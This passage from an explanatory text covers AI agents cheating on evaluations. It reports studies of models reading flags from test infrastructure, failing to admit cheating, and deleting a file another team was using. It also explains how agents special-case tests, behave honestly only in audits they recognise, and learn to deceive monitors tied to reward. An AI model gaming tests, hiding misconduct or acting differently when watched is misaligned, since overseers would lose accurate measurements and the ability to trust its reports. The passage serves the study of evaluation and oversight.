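Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, varied only the wording of the task. The study gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. In such tasks, the agent has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text called a flag. The grading program checks only the flag, so an agent can also pass by finding a published solution or reading the flag from the files that run the test.

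With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. They still cheated when told to solve the challenge legitimately. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% with ordinary instructions to 8.5% with the strictest ones, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure.

That is a large improvement for a change that takes almost no effort. But four models cheated more under the strictest instructions, and eight still passed some tasks by cheating. The cheating also shifted from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure. The check accepted a stolen flag under all three sets of instructions, so any model that ignored the warning could still use the loophole.

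The UK's AI Security Institute also found that all five leading models it tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, July 2026).

In more recent tests, models differed widely in how often they cheated. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another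 team was still using.

These rates are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because agents could do Gray Swan's tasks honestly, whereas cheating was the only way to pass the tests in *ImpossibleBench*. The Gray Swan rates still show that a capable agent need not cheat often. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, which makes it harder for a model to score well by learning the specific scenarios.

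### Agents that recognize a test

One form of cheating that Zhong and colleagues observed was *special-casing*, in which an agent writes a program that checks for the exact test being run and returns the expected answer. The program may behave quite differently on any other input. This is a simple version of strategy C from the earlier example, which used an exploit only where it detected that the exploit would work.

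Hiding the test inputs prevents special-casing, because the agent does not know which inputs to look for. But an agent may still recognize a test from its surroundings, such as an unusually tidy set of files or a task that nobody would need done. Ofria's digital organisms replicated slowly only when they received the inputs that marked the test environment. If an AI agent learned to distinguish tests in a similar way, it could behave well in every test it recognized and cheat elsewhere.

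Audits deter cheating less when an agent can recognize some of them. Suppose that an agent gains 1 by cheating on an unaudited task and loses 20 by cheating on an audited one. If auditors check 5% of tasks and the agent can't tell which, cheating on every task gains an average of 0.95 per task and loses 1.0, so the agent does better by being honest. If the agent recognizes half of the audits and behaves well in them, the average loss falls to 0.5 and it does better by cheating. Auditors would then have to check more than 9% of tasks to make honesty the better strategy again.

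An agent's ability to recognize tests also distorts measurements of cheating. An agent that recognizes 90% of tests, and cheats whenever it sees no sign of one, will cheat in 10% of tests and 100% of real tasks. A low cheating rate in tests can therefore come from honest behaviour or from good recognition, and more tests of the same kind will not distinguish the two.

Varying the tests makes them harder for agents to recognize if it removes the cues they share. Random file names will not help if every test involves the same improbable situation. The most convincing tests are copies of real tasks with one detail changed, since most of their cues also occur in ordinary use. But the changed detail can become a cue too. If developers trained agents on many tasks with contradictory tests, the agents might learn to be honest specifically in that situation.

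Another approach, like Ofria's final solution, is to monitor the agent's real work instead of using a separate test. Zhong and colleagues found that language models detected 86 to 89% of the cheating on short programming problems, but only 42 to 65% on the more complex tasks with real bugs. Monitoring removes the difference between test and use, but the monitor can also make mistakes. If its output becomes part of the training reward, the agent may learn to deceive it.

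### How rewards differ from physics

Much of what researchers learned from chips and simulators also applies to rewards. For example, it helps to use judges with different histories, and researchers need to vary the specific feature that a policy exploits.

But randomizing a reward has a different mathematical effect from randomizing physics. Suppose that training picks one of several reward functions r₁, …, r_J at random for each episode, and that the agent has no information about which one it picked. The policy's expected return is then

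(1/J) Σ_j E[Σ_t r_j(s_t, a_t)] = E[Σ_t r̄(s_t, a_t)]

where r̄ is the average of the J functions. Training on random rewards therefore has exactly the same goal as training on one fixed reward, their average. If the random changes average out to zero, they make learning noisier but leave the best policy unchanged. Random friction does not reduce to average friction in this way, because a policy that suits the average may fail on both slippery and rough floors. To get more than an average from several rewards, the designer has to combine them differently, for example by taking the lowest score or penalizing disagreement.

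These rules also fail to remove a flaw that all the rewards share, and varying everything else can make an optimizer more likely to learn to exploit it. Suppose honest work scores 0.8 in every condition, exploiting a scoring flaw scores 0.95 in every condition, and a trick that depends on an accident scores 1.0 in half the conditions and 0.1 in the rest. In a single condition where the trick works, an optimizer will choose the trick. Over all the conditions, the trick averages only 0.55, so the optimizer will choose the scoring flaw, which has both the highest average and the highest worst-case score.

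The resulting policy may also be harder to correct, because it exploits the scoring flaw and will keep scoring well in new conditions. That consistency may look like evidence that it has learned the task. The assistant that wrote lists, for example, had learned a habit that earned a high reward across many different conversations. A policy that relied on the accident would fail in many new conditions, and somebody would probably notice.

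A designer can often check a robot's simulated performance with a tape measure, because the distance the real robot walks does not depend on the simulator. There may be no equally simple way to measure whether an answer is helpful. People can rate a sample of answers, but if they score longer ones higher, as the reward model does, their ratings will not expose the error. A better check would measure something that length does not affect, such as whether a reader can use the summary to answer questions about the original post.
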